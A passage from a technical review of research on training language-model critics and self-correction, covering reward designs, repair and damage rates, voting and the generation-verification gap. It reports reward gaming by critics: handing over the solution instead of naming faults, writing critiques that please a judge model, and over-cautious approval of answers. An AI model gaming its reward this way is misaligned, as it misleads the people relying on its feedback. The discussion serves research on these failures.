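P(revision is right after a real charge) − P(revision is right after a false charge)

The synthesizer's success rate can be similar after true and false criticism because the synthesizer is either too weak or too strong. Suppose a weak synthesizer repairs a wrong answer only 10% of the time, even after the critic identifies the real error. Under Motwani and colleagues' rule, a critique counts as good only if at least two of three revisions are right, so about 97% of these accurate critiques would count as bad. If a strong synthesizer solves the problem itself 90% of the time, even after false criticism, about 97% of the false critiques would count as good. In both cases, most critiques of an answer get the same label, which leaves few pairs of good and bad critiques for the critic to learn from.

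*MarsRL* gives an example in which the first answer is right, the critic wrongly rejects it, and the synthesizer still returns the right answer. A shared reward would reward the critic despite its mistake. Separate rewards prevent this, and they also keep an accurate critic from losing its reward because the synthesizer is weak. But a reward for the critic's verdict doesn't measure whether its reasons were sound or its critique was useful.

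The final accuracy of a three-role system can't show which role caused its errors. A more informative test would be to give the synthesizer matched sets of true and false criticisms and measure how often it repairs or damages answers in each set. Giving the same criticisms to a weaker and a stronger synthesizer would show how much of the critic's apparent quality depends on the synthesizer.

### Merging several answers

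Synthesizers can also combine several answers. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, asked four older open models a question, showed them answers from six simulated peers, and asked again. When three peers gave the right answer and the others gave three different wrong ones, the models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers and corrected 32.7% of their wrong ones. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9% of their right answers. When all six gave the right answer, the models corrected only 51.5% of their wrong ones.

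Part of this imbalance may arise because the questions a model first gets wrong are harder. Models also varied widely around these averages. Qwen2.5-7B followed unanimous peers almost every time, abandoning 95.5% of its right answers and correcting 98.2% of its wrong ones. Gemma-2-9B rarely changed its answers, abandoning 18.4% of the right ones and correcting 5.0% of the wrong ones. Neither model did much to distinguish right peers from wrong ones. The peers also gave no reasons, so the experiment doesn't show how a synthesizer would weigh six detailed critiques.

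Labelling a peer as a team leader or research director made the models follow that peer more often, whether or not the peer was right. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the damage only when all the peers were wrong, and asking them to reflect and revise made them less likely to change any answer. All the peers could realistically be wrong at once when the answers come from similar models, which tend to make the same mistakes.

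The last step in Xu and colleagues' method is a small synthesizer of this kind, a separate model that reads the question and the candidate answers, reasons briefly and picks one. Rates calculated from the results for the 9-billion-parameter model show that this step raised the share of wrong answers corrected from 15% to 25%, but also raised the share of right answers made wrong from 3.6% to 9.8%. The step still produced more right answers overall because fewer than half of the first answers were right. If these rates held for a better generator, revision with the synthesizer would stop helping once 72% of first answers were right, compared with 81% without it.

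## Critics rewarded for the improvement of the answer

Grading critiques takes a lot of skilled work, for which OpenAI relied on contractors and DeepSeek on mathematical experts. Rewarding a critic for how much its criticism improves the answer avoids this work, because a script can run the revised program or compare the new answer with a known one. Several groups built training methods on this idea in 2025. The methods differ mainly in what they count as an improvement.

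### Three measures of improvement

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic for programming problems with a method called CTRL. The critic earns 1 if the revised program passes every unit test and 0 if it doesn't. The generator, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, stays frozen. The critic first imitates critiques written with the help of test results, and then learns by reinforcement. For each program it writes several critiques, and each one gets the score

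advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Critiques with a positive score become more probable.

Without a critic, the generator solved 7.9% of CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems. The repair and damage rates below are calculated from the paper's figures.

| Critic | Repair rate | Damage rate | Solved after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.5% | 23% | 8.4% |
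| After imitation | 3.8% | 38% | 8.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 5.1% | 11% | 11.8% |

About two thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning came from spoiling fewer right programs, and only a third from repairing more wrong ones.

*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* describes RCO, a method that also works for dialogue and summaries, which have no unit tests. The generator writes five revisions for each critique, and a judge model compares each revision with the first answer twice, swapping their order. A win for the revision counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and the critic's reward is the average of the ten results. To compare this with grading critiques directly, the researchers also trained critics on the same judge's preferences between critiques. With LLaMA-2-7B-Chat as the critic, GPT-4 compared the revisions with the first answers, and the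 revisions scored 81.1% under RCO and 72.3% under the alternative. But RCO's reward still depends on a model's judgment, so it can also be hacked.

Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, combine the revision with a verdict:

reward = (1 if the verdict is right) + λ × (share of revisions that are right)

The second term applies only if the first answer was wrong and the critic labeled it wrong. A critic therefore earns no reward for a lucky revision after a wrong verdict, and when the first answer is right, its reward depends only on the verdict.

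They added the second term, the revision reward, because accurate verdicts alone had barely improved the generator's answers. A critic trained by imitation gave the right verdict on 80.6% of answers to AIME 2025 problems, yet its criticism raised the generator's accuracy only from 14.4% to 15.0%. Reinforcement learning on verdicts raised the generator's accuracy to 18.5%. Further training raised it to 19.6% with the verdict reward alone and to 21.2% with the revision reward added, so the revision reward contributed 1.6 points of a total gain of 6.8. With a stronger reasoning model as both generator and critic, adding the revision reward raised accuracy on AIME 2025 by about a point and lowered it on AIME 2024 by slightly less.

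### Over-cautious and aggressive critics

Xi and colleagues studied what happens inside a critic that is rewarded only for the revision. They used Qwen2.5-3B as both generator and critic on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Before freezing the generator, they trained it to follow critiques faithfully, so that a bad revision would usually reflect bad advice.

They tried three rewards. Let C(y) be 1 if answer y is right and 0 if it is wrong, with y as the first answer and y′ as the revision. The first reward is C(y′), the second is C(y′) − C(y), and the third pays most for repairs:

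| First answer | Revision | C(y′) | C(y′) − C(y) | Repair-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The first two rewards produced an over-cautious critic. It protected right answers but barely improved at getting wrong ones fixed, because it mostly encouraged the generator to keep its answer. That the two rewards had the same effect is unsurprising, since for any given first answer they differ only by a constant and so rank critiques in the same order.

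The repair-weighted reward produced an aggressive critic. More wrong answers became right, but the critic didn't learn to preserve the right ones. In both cases, the accuracy of the revised answers was disappointing.

The rewards can push a critic in opposite directions. Suppose that urging a change repairs 20% of wrong answers and spoils 50% of right ones, while approval leaves every answer as it was. Under either of the first two rewards, urging a change raises the critic's expected reward only if the answer is more than 71% likely to be wrong. Under the third, the penalty for a spoiled answer is only 0.2, so the threshold falls to 33%. A critic that can't tell right answers from wrong ones very well will therefore approve most answers under the first two rewards and urge changes to most of them under the third.

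Xi and colleagues tracked the critic's verdicts on right and wrong first answers separately, and found that each of the three rewards improved the verdicts on one group and made them worse on the other. This happened even though better judgement would earn more under all three rewards. The researchers think this may be because the rewards all depend on the generator's answers, so training focuses on useful advice and neglects the verdict. Good judgement can also go unrewarded when the generator is weak, since the critic earns no more for rejecting a wrong answer that the generator can't repair than for approving it.

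### A separate reward for the verdict

The remedy in *Critique-RL* has two stages. The first rewards only correct verdicts. In the second, the objective is

C(y′) + β₁ × (1 if the verdict is right) − β₂ × (distance from the first-stage critic)

The last term penalizes drift from the critic that had learned to give accurate verdicts. The paper gives β₁ as 0.2 in one place and 0.9 in another, but reports that the results are not sensitive to its value.

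Xi and colleagues trained on three sets of mathematics problems and tested on those and two others. They also trained a critic with CTRL's method on the same data. These are the results with Qwen2.5-7B:

| Test | No critic | CTRL | *Critique-RL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 45.7% | 53.9% | 58.4% |
| GSM8K | 75.7% | 81.4% | 87.7% |
| AQuA | 63.4% | 65.0% | 65.8% |
| SVAMP (not in training) | 80.3% | 85.1% | 89.7% |
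| TheoremQA (not in training) | 19.4% | 21.1% | 21.4% |

The paper's headline gains of 9.02% on familiar tasks and 5.70% on unfamiliar ones are average increases from the first column to the last, in percentage points. Compared with CTRL, the gains are 3.9 and 2.5 points. The critic's verdicts improved more than the answers did. On MATH, 85.2% of its verdicts were right, compared with 71.4% for CTRL's.

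The researchers then removed parts of the method, using the smaller Qwen2.5-3B:

| Training | MATH, answers right | MATH, verdicts right | AQuA, answers right | AQuA, verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 48.6% | 82.8% | 56.7% | 69.9% |
| Second stage only | 47.6% | 79.7% | 53.9% | 66.5% |
| First stage only | 45.9% | 78.7% | 54.7% | 68.2% |
| Both stages, but nothing to protect the verdict in the second | 47.3% | 77.7% | 53.5% | 61.6% |

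On AQuA, the original problem returned when no part of the second stage preserved verdict accuracy, which fell from 68.2% to 61.6%. But using only the second stage, with its verdict reward, comes within a point of the full method on MATH, so rewarding the verdict may matter more than rewarding it first. The choice between the three original rewards also mattered much less once the verdict had its own reward. Swapping the other two into the second stage gave 48.2% and 47.7% on MATH. The researchers report the best result from each training run, so I wouldn't read much into differences of about a point.

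The method needs true labels throughout training, for first answers as well as revisions, although the finished critic works without them. In a summarization experiment, Xi and colleagues replaced the labels with a reward model's scores. The critic's ratings moved much closer to the reward model's, and the revised summaries scored higher. However, the same reward model supplied the scores in both training and testing, so the higher scores don't show that the summaries became better for readers.

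Rewarding a critic for its verdict also leaves its reasons ungraded, a problem that DeepSeek's meta-verifier was meant to solve. Rewarding the critic for how much the revised answer improves only partly solves it, because a critic can help the generator without naming any fault.

### Handing over the answer

The quickest way for a critic to make a revision right is to include the right answer in the critique. For the program that computes a median, a critic could ignore the bug and write out a correct function. The generator would copy it, the tests would pass, and the critic would earn full reward without criticising anything. Such a critic is a second solver, so it helps only on problems it can solve itself, and it is little use to someone who wants to know what was wrong with the original.

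Tang and colleagues list answer leakage among the known problems with critics. They used a set of rules to filter it out of the examples for the imitation stage, but their reward doesn't penalize it. The later reinforcement learning could therefore bring it back, and they don't report how often it occurred.

The evidence from CTRL is ambiguous about whether its trained critic supplies its own solutions. The critic led to much larger rewrites than self-criticism did, with an average similarity between old and new programs of 0.31 compared with 0.48. Xie and colleagues take this as evidence that the critic recommends structural changes where needed, but a critic that supplied its own solutions could have the same effect. However, the critic raised GPT-4o's score on CodeContests from 20.6% to 23.0%, although the model it was trained from solves under 8% of those problems alone. That makes it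 less likely that GPT-4o was only copying the critic's solutions, though the gain could still come from a few problems that only the critic could solve.

Leakage may do more harm when the generator learns from its revisions. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a larger "teacher" model sees the reference answer and criticises a small "student" model's wrong solutions to mathematics problems. The student rewrites its solution from the last error onwards, then trains on the rewrite without seeing the criticism. Removing the reference answer from the feedback lowered the student's average accuracy by 0.85 points. Removing the critique but keeping the answer lowered it by 5.90 points, which was worse than ordinary training without rewrites. The researchers suggest that the student reached the given answer without correcting its derivation, and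 so learned to state answers instead of working them out.

Researchers who train tutoring models have the same problem, because a tutor can raise a student's score by dictating the solution. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025), a judge model reads each conversation and rejects it if the tutor gave away the answer or solved key steps alone. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) rewards the tutor for the student's progress only if everything the tutor states is correct and the tutor neither provides the solution nor makes the remaining work trivial. Otherwise, the tutor gets a penalty however much the student improved.

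A critic's reward could include the same condition, but a judge would then have to decide where a useful hint becomes a solution. For short programs, the two can be almost identical. For example, the most helpful criticism of the median program is that it should average the two middle values when the length is even, which leaves the generator little to do.

### Improvements that would have happened anyway

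A generator often improves its answer on a second try, regardless of what the critic wrote. In the tests of RCO, generators that revised their answers without any critic scored 72.6% when GPT-4 compared the revised answers with the first ones. Generators that received critiques from the untrained LLaMA-2-7B-Chat scored 70.8%.

*Critique-RL* reports a more extreme case, in which the generator was a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and the test was TheoremQA. The critic trained with CTRL's method gave the right verdict on 21% of answers, so it can't have flagged more than about 27% of the wrong ones. The generator's accuracy still rose from 21.6% to 29.0%. With the *Critique-RL* critic, whose verdicts were right 51% of the time, it rose to 30.4%, so most of the improvement probably came from the generator trying again.

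In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) aimed to exclude this unearned credit in creative writing and research reports, where no test can check the result. They first changed the model in one role at a time on WritingBench, a benchmark of writing tasks. Larger critics wrote critiques that a judge model rated more highly, but the same generator didn't follow them more closely on average, and its revisions improved only slightly. Larger generators followed the same critiques much better and gained more from them.

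In one example, a Qwen3-8B generator had to revise a martial-arts story. A small critic asked for local changes, such as adding a rival, and the generator made most of them. A larger critic asked for a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, the motives, the climax and the ending. The judge rated the larger critic's critique higher (9.00 against 8.33 out of 10), but the generator adopted only isolated pieces of it and scored 3.50 for following it, against 8.75 for following the small critic's. Kim and colleagues conclude that a critique's usefulness depends on the model that has to carry it out, which is what they mean by an "actor-conditioned" critic.

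Their reward, TAISCORE, comes from a judge model, gpt-oss-120B, that reads the task, the first answer, the critique and the revision together. It rates four things:

- whether the critique is valid, specific and important
- whether the generator followed it
- whether the aspect it addressed improved
- whether critique and revision stayed faithful to the task

It then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which is the critic's reward. A vague critique should score badly even if the revision happens to be good. The generator then trains on pairs in which a judge that hasn't seen the critique prefers the revision to the first answer. In the full method, the critic and generator take turns for three rounds, so that the critic can adapt to what the generator can now do.

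The table shows gains on WritingBench over the first answers of Qwen3-8B, which scored 72.33 out of 100. The first column gives the gains from immediate revisions, and the second gives the gains in the generator's first answers after training.

| Critic | Revision | After training the generator |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.97 | not tested |
| Untrained gpt-oss-120B | +1.49 | +3.08 |
| Rewarded for a better revision | +2.11 | +3.30 |
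| Rewarded for a good critique | +1.90 | +2.85 |
| Rewarded by TAISCORE | +2.78 | +3.63 |
| TAISCORE, taking turns with the generator | not tested | +4.39 |

With the critic rewarded for better revisions, the gain was 2.11 points, but nearly half of that would have come without a critic. When the researchers shuffled the TAISCORE critic's critiques so that each answer received one written for a different answer, the gain fell to 0.55 points, so the content of the critiques does matter.

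But the advantage over the simpler reward shrinks to a third of a point once the generator has trained. One reason may be that the simpler reward already excludes some unearned credit. Both critics learn by comparing four critiques of the same first answer. An improvement that would follow any critique raises all four rewards equally, so subtracting their average removes it. The remaining unearned credit comes from luck, when one revision happens to turn out well. Sampling several revisions per critique, as RCO and *RefCritic* do, reduces the effect of luck.

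TAISCORE doesn't measure what the critique caused, either. A critic that predicts a change the generator would have made anyway can score well on all four counts. Subtracting the quality of a revision written without the critique would correct for this more directly. Kim and colleagues ran that comparison as a test but didn't include it in the reward. Their method also loses the original advantage of rewarding improvement, which was that no judge had to read and grade the critique. A critic could now learn to write critiques that get high grades from the judge without improving the answer.

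Language models did most of the judging. To check the reward, Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 800 revisions, and it agreed with gpt-oss-120B on 77.9% of the pairs that neither model scored as a tie. Three university students also compared answers to 50 writing prompts without knowing which system had produced them. By majority vote, they preferred the generator trained with the TAISCORE critic to the original generator on 42 prompts, and to the generator trained with the untrained 120B critic on 35. They preferred the full method to the single-stage version on 36. The students didn't compare TAISCORE with the reward for better revisions, so the evidence that tracing credit adds to the benefit of training a critic comes from model judges.

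A critic tailored to one generator is less helpful to others. Critics trained with Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B gave Qwen3-8B gains of 2.29 and 2.75 points, compared with 3.63 from its own critic, and both did worse than the untrained 120B critic. CTRL shows a similar weakness outside CodeContests. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o solved 33.4% of problems after one round with the trained critic and 35.4% with the same critic before training.

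## Self-correction without external ground truth

Nearly all the critics described so far got their reward from known answers, unit tests or a judge. A model can also review and revise its own answer without outside information, which researchers call intrinsic self-correction. They have disagreed about whether it works, partly because they don't always count the same things as outside information.

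Suppose a model revises the three-line median program. Ground truth is available during the revision if a script runs the program and reports a wrong result for [1, 2, 3, 4]. It was available only in training if tests rewarded the model then but nobody runs any now. If there were never any tests or labels, the model can only compare its own judgments with one another. Success with a script is weak evidence that a model will succeed without one.

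### Labels that decided when to stop

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that the gains of two well-known methods, RCI and Reflexion, came from using true labels. Both methods checked each answer against the true label and stopped revising once it was right. Revision could therefore fix wrong answers but not spoil right ones, which made the damage rate zero.

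The researchers reproduced the gains with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then removed the labels. Each model answered, reviewed its answer and answered again using the review, for up to two rounds. The tests were GSM8K, CommonSenseQA and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

| Model and test | First answer | Revised, stopping when right | Revised without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
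| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Even the gains with labels may not reflect much skill. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a program that guessed at random among those not yet ruled out would fix a quarter of the wrong answers on its first retry and a third of the rest on its second, or half in total. That would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, nearly as high as its own revisions did, and GPT-4's from 82% to 91%, higher than its own revisions did.

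When GPT-3.5 tried to correct its own GSM8K answers without labels, it changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. On CommonSenseQA, the wrong options often look somewhat relevant, and the researchers suspect that asking the model to look for problems pushes it towards one of them.

The damage depended on the model and the wording of the review prompt. Huang and colleagues tried three prompts with GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2. None improved accuracy, but the best one lowered GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by only half a point on each test after two rounds, which is one question out of 200. Llama 2 lost at least 20 points on both tests with every prompt. So the results are much stronger evidence against asking a weak model to review itself than against asking a strong one.

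Some other apparent gains came from incomplete instructions. One task was to write sentences containing a given set of concepts, and the review prompt explained the requirements better than the original prompt. Revision raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements in the first prompt, the first attempts scored 81.8%, and revision lowered that to 75.1%.

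Something similar may explain why self-correction looks better on tests of social bias. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tested Mistral-7B on questions about people of different ages where the text didn't contain the answer. Telling the model not to rely on stereotypes raised its share of unbiased answers from 58.6% to 87.0%. The instruction tells the model which standard to apply, though it doesn't contain the answers. In a related test on toxic language, the model's revisions reduced toxicity more often than the model picked the less toxic of two of its own responses, so it could improve a response without reliably recognizing the improvement.

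### Voting over equally many answers

Revision uses extra computation, so a fair test compares it with a simpler method given the same amount. The usual choice is self-consistency, which samples several independent answers and keeps the most common. Huang and colleagues compared self-consistency on GSM8K with multi-agent debate, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 read one another's answers and revise their own. This kind of debate involves no training and no opposed rewards, unlike debates in which a critic learns to persuade a judge.

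| Method | Answers generated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 1 | 76.7% |
| Majority vote | 3 | 82.5% |
| Debate, one round | 6 | 83.2% |
| Majority vote | 6 | 85.3% |
| Debate, two rounds | 9 | 83.0% |
| Majority vote | 9 | 88.2% |

Debate scores higher than a vote among three answers, but it generates six or nine answers. When both methods use nine, voting scores about five points higher. Huang and colleagues conclude that debate improves answers by making them more consistent, not by correcting errors, and that voting is a better way to achieve consistency.

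Voting has limits too. If each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, at least two of three are right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

At p = 0.767, this is 86%, but the measured figure was 82.5%, probably because the model gets some questions wrong on almost every attempt, and more votes don't help with those. Voting also requires answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice options, so it can't choose among essays or proofs.

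### Finding an error and fixing it

Self-correction might fail because the model can't find its errors or because it can't fix them. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested these abilities separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically. For four of the tasks, annotators without special expertise marked the first mistake in each solution, and they almost always agreed. A program marked most of the solutions for the fifth task.

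GPT-4, the best of five models, exactly located the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in 52.9% of cases. PaLM 2 reached at most 24.7%. Checking every step separately often found more mistakes but raised more false alarms on flawless solutions, as one would expect if each check has some chance of flagging a correct step. With a 5% chance per step, a flawless ten-step solution would raise at least one false alarm 40% of the time.

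The researchers then gave PaLM 2 the location of the first mistake. The model rewrote that step, making up to eight attempts to produce something different, and continued from there. For comparison, they had it restart from a randomly chosen step.

| Task | Repair rate, true location | Damage rate, true location | Repair rate, random location | Damage rate, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
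| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.1% | 11.8% | 15.6% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 43.9% | 6.7% | 20.4% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 11.4% | 21.6% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 0.0% | 10.6% | 8.9% |
| Closing brackets | 18.1% | 6.8% | 5.2% | 15.9% |

Giving the model the location of the mistake helped it correct more wrong answers on every task. Revision still made some right answers wrong, because a solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer, and rewriting the mistaken step may change that answer. On the task with swapped objects, revision would stop helping once about 87% of first answers were right. The estimates of how often right answers became wrong are rough, since most of the tasks included only 45 right answers.

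Tyen and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle to self-correction is finding mistakes. They simulated critics of varying accuracy and found that, on most tasks, revision fixed more answers than it broke once the critic located 60% to 70% of mistakes correctly. They also trained a small model to locate mistakes, holding out each of the five tasks in turn for testing. It beat the much larger PaLM 2 on four of the held-out tasks but didn't reach that threshold on any of the five.

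In their 2024 survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi and colleagues found no earlier work in which a model's own prompted feedback led to successful self-correction on general tasks. They did find successes with reliable outside feedback, after large-scale fine-tuning, and on a few unusually suitable tasks. This research tested models that predate today's long private reasoning, so as a measure of what models can do, it is now mostly of historical interest.

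### A critic that imitates a copy with the solution

Developers can use known answers in training to produce a model that later revises without them. SCoRe, which Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses reinforcement learning to train a generator to correct itself over more than one attempt, with known answers supplying the reward.

Known answers can teach a critic that a solution is wrong without teaching it where the fault is. Wu and Raghunathan approach this problem with self-trained verification. A model that can't find a flaw on its own may find it by comparing the attempt with a correct solution, so they use two copies of the same model. The "teacher" copy sees the problem, the attempt and a reference solution. The "student" copy, which becomes the critic, sees only the problem and the attempt. The training minimizes

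D(student's critique, teacher's critique) + λ × (loss for wrong verdicts)

D measures how far apart the two copies' probabilities are for each next piece of text, and λ sets the weight of the reward for a verdict that matches the true label. The student writes the critiques during training, and the teacher's probabilities show how a better-informed critic would have continued them. Training the student to copy finished critiques from the teacher didn't help. The researchers suggest this is because the student never trains on its own text, so it does badly once it departs from what the teacher would have written.

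Their main experiments used Qwen3-8B as both generator and critic, on mathematics problems that it solved in fewer than a fifth of 32 attempts ("hard") or never solved ("hardest"). The loop ran until the critic accepted an answer or 20 rounds had passed.

The untrained critic's scores rose from round to round while accuracy stagnated, much like the score inflation in the essay experiment. Training the critic only on verdicts helped slightly. The self-trained critic brought accuracy to 5.5% on the hardest problems, up to twice as high as with the untrained critic, and to 27.4% on the hard problems, compared with 20.6%. The headline claim that the method roughly doubles accuracy therefore fits the hardest problems, where accuracy stayed low, better than the hard ones, where it rose by a third. The much larger Qwen3-32B, without a critic, reached 2.7% on the hardest problems and 17.8% on the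 hard ones.

The gains were larger on science questions, which the researchers selected in the same way:

| System | Hardest questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no critic | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained critic | 2.1% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, self-trained critic | 21.0% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, no critic | 8.9% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, no critic | 8.0% | 23.6% |

If many of these questions have only a few possible answers, part of the gain could come from ruling out wrong ones, as in the CommonSenseQA calculation. A critic that recognizes wrong answers would then help even if its explanations were poor.

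In a further test on the hard mathematics problems, the researchers isolated the effect of the explanations by replacing the critic's verdicts with true ones and varying only the feedback. The untrained critic's feedback raised accuracy by 5.2 points over a bare statement that the solution appeared to be incorrect, and the self-trained critic's feedback raised it by another 3.2 points. Qwen3-8B could therefore write useful criticism without special training, as long as it was told which answers were wrong. Similarly, the model that Tyen and colleagues tested fixed many mistakes once it was given their locations.

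The trained critic's verdicts were also more reliable. For the same share of solutions accepted, three to five times as many of the accepted ones were right. This partly answers the worry that a student might copy the confident tone of a teacher that has seen the solution and so invent faults, though reliable verdicts don't prove that the faults the critic names are real.

### Training the generator inside the loop

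Wu and Raghunathan next trained a generator on revisions, starting from one that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning. A frozen critic commented on the generator's answers, and they rewarded the generator when its final answer matched the known one. They also tried a version in which the generator criticised its own answers and no model had access to a reference solution.

| Further training | First answer | After 20 rounds |
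|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| With the first half of a reference solution as a start | 29.1% | 38.5% |
| With its own criticism | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| With the self-trained critic | 31.2% | 43.3% |

These are averages over the hard and hardest mathematics problems. The generator's first answers improved even though its reward depended only on its final answer. Additional ordinary training produced no improvement. One possible explanation is that criticism helps the generator reach some correct answers it would never have produced otherwise, and the reward can then reinforce them.

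Self-criticism accounted for 6.1 of the 7.5 points of improvement in first answers, so reference solutions may matter less than practice at revising. But the reward in this version still relied on ground-truth final answers, so the result doesn't show that a model can improve without any ground truth.

The researchers also compared the revision loop with sampling the same number of independent answers and letting the critic choose one. Revision did better with the original generator and with the one trained inside the loop, but not with the generator trained only to give good first answers, which had never learned to use feedback. A majority vote would be little use on the hardest problems, because right answers there are too rare to win.

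### Learning to check as a way of learning to solve

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, rewarded a model only for judging correctly which of its own solutions to mathematics problems were right, not for solving the problems. They used the known answers to label the solutions. Each batch contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a model that always approved or always objected would have earned only half the reward. They compared this method with ordinary training to solve the same problems, using three sizes of Qwen2.5.

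| Model size | Problems solved, trained to solve | Problems solved, trained to check | Checking, untrained | Checking, trained to solve | Checking, trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The "solved" columns show average scores on six mathematics benchmarks. The "checking" columns show how accurately each model judged another model's solutions. Models trained only to check solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them. They also wrote less, and the largest one wrote about a quarter as much.

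Chen and colleagues say that learning to solve problems doesn't teach a model to check solutions. That holds for the two smaller models in the table, but training the largest to solve improved its checking by 4.4 points, almost as much as the 5.0 points from training it to check. The asymmetry may shrink as models grow, although three models aren't enough to establish a trend.

Alternating between the two kinds of training worked best, with averages of 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3%. For the smallest model, after training to check, combining voting with self-checking raised scores on three of four benchmarks by 1.2 to 3.4 points over voting alone and left the fourth unchanged. Without that training, adding self-checks made almost no difference on three benchmarks and lowered the score on the fourth by 3.6 points.

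### Can a closed loop add information?

If no labels exist even in training, there is a simple argument that self-correction must fail. The loop takes in nothing new, so it can't know more at the end than at the start. Information theory makes the premise precise. Let T be the true answer, K everything the system has to work with (the question and the model's weights), and R the revised answer. R is computed from K and perhaps some random choices unrelated to T. The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem, then gives

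I(T; R) ≤ I(T; K)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. No amount of revision can reveal more about the truth than K already does. If someone's birthday is neither in the question nor in the weights, no number of critics will find it.

The first answer, A, is subject to the same limit, but it may fall far short of it. The theorem rules out rising above K but allows an answer to get closer to it. The number RSA-2048, for example, fully determines its prime factors, but nobody has computed them. In mathematics, a model usually lacks a successful computation, which more attempts and checks can supply. Majority voting raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K from 76.7% to 88.2% without any outside information.

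Checking can achieve more than voting when checking a solution is easier than producing one. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a generator gets each next step right 20% of the time. It solves the problem about once in ten million attempts. With a perfect checker and up to 20 tries at each step, it succeeds 89% of the time.

The checker lowers the success rate far more by accepting wrong steps than by rejecting correct ones. If it wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, the success rate falls only to 86%, because the generator can try again. If it instead accepts 5% of wrong steps, about one accepted step in six is wrong, and the whole solution is right only 16% of the time.

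*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) gives general proofs that a checker that learns to judge individual steps can turn a weak generator into a strong one, and that the rate of wrong solutions depends mainly on how often the checker accepts wrong steps. But the checker has to learn from an expert who points out the first faulty step, or from a small set of correct solutions to each training problem. The theory therefore explains how a system can make good use of a reliable checker, but not how to get one without labels.

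### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a model's own checking can contribute. Their generation-verification gap is

gap = accuracy of the answers after weighting by the check − accuracy of all the answers

In the simplest version, the model generates many answers and discards those it rates poorly. If half of its answers are right, and it keeps 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, two thirds of the remaining answers are right. The gap between accuracy before and after filtering is then about 17 points. If the model keeps the same share of right and wrong answers, the gap is zero. The true answers serve only to measure the gap.

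The researchers sampled 128 answers per question from base models, which had no training as assistants. The table compares results on trivia questions and small Sudoku puzzles for three sizes of Qwen2.

| Model size | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

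The trivia result is expected under the information argument, since a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. The Sudoku result is more surprising, because checking a finished grid takes much less work than filling one in. Even so, only the largest models gained from checking, which suggests that the smaller ones couldn't carry out the check.

On mathematics, the smallest models also had no gap. In larger models, the gap as a share of the remaining errors grew with pretraining compute, at least for the more reliable checking methods. With a fixed critic, the gap shrank as the generator became stronger, because its errors were harder to detect.

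Song and colleagues then repeatedly trained models on answers the models themselves had approved. On GSM8K, the gap almost disappeared within two or three rounds, at a similar rate in models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models' answers also became less varied, so a large sample was less likely to contain a correct one. The researchers suggest that the check rejected rare correct answers. Part of the first-round improvement came from the two smaller models learning to put their answers in the required format, rather than from better reasoning.

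### Rewarding agreement with the majority

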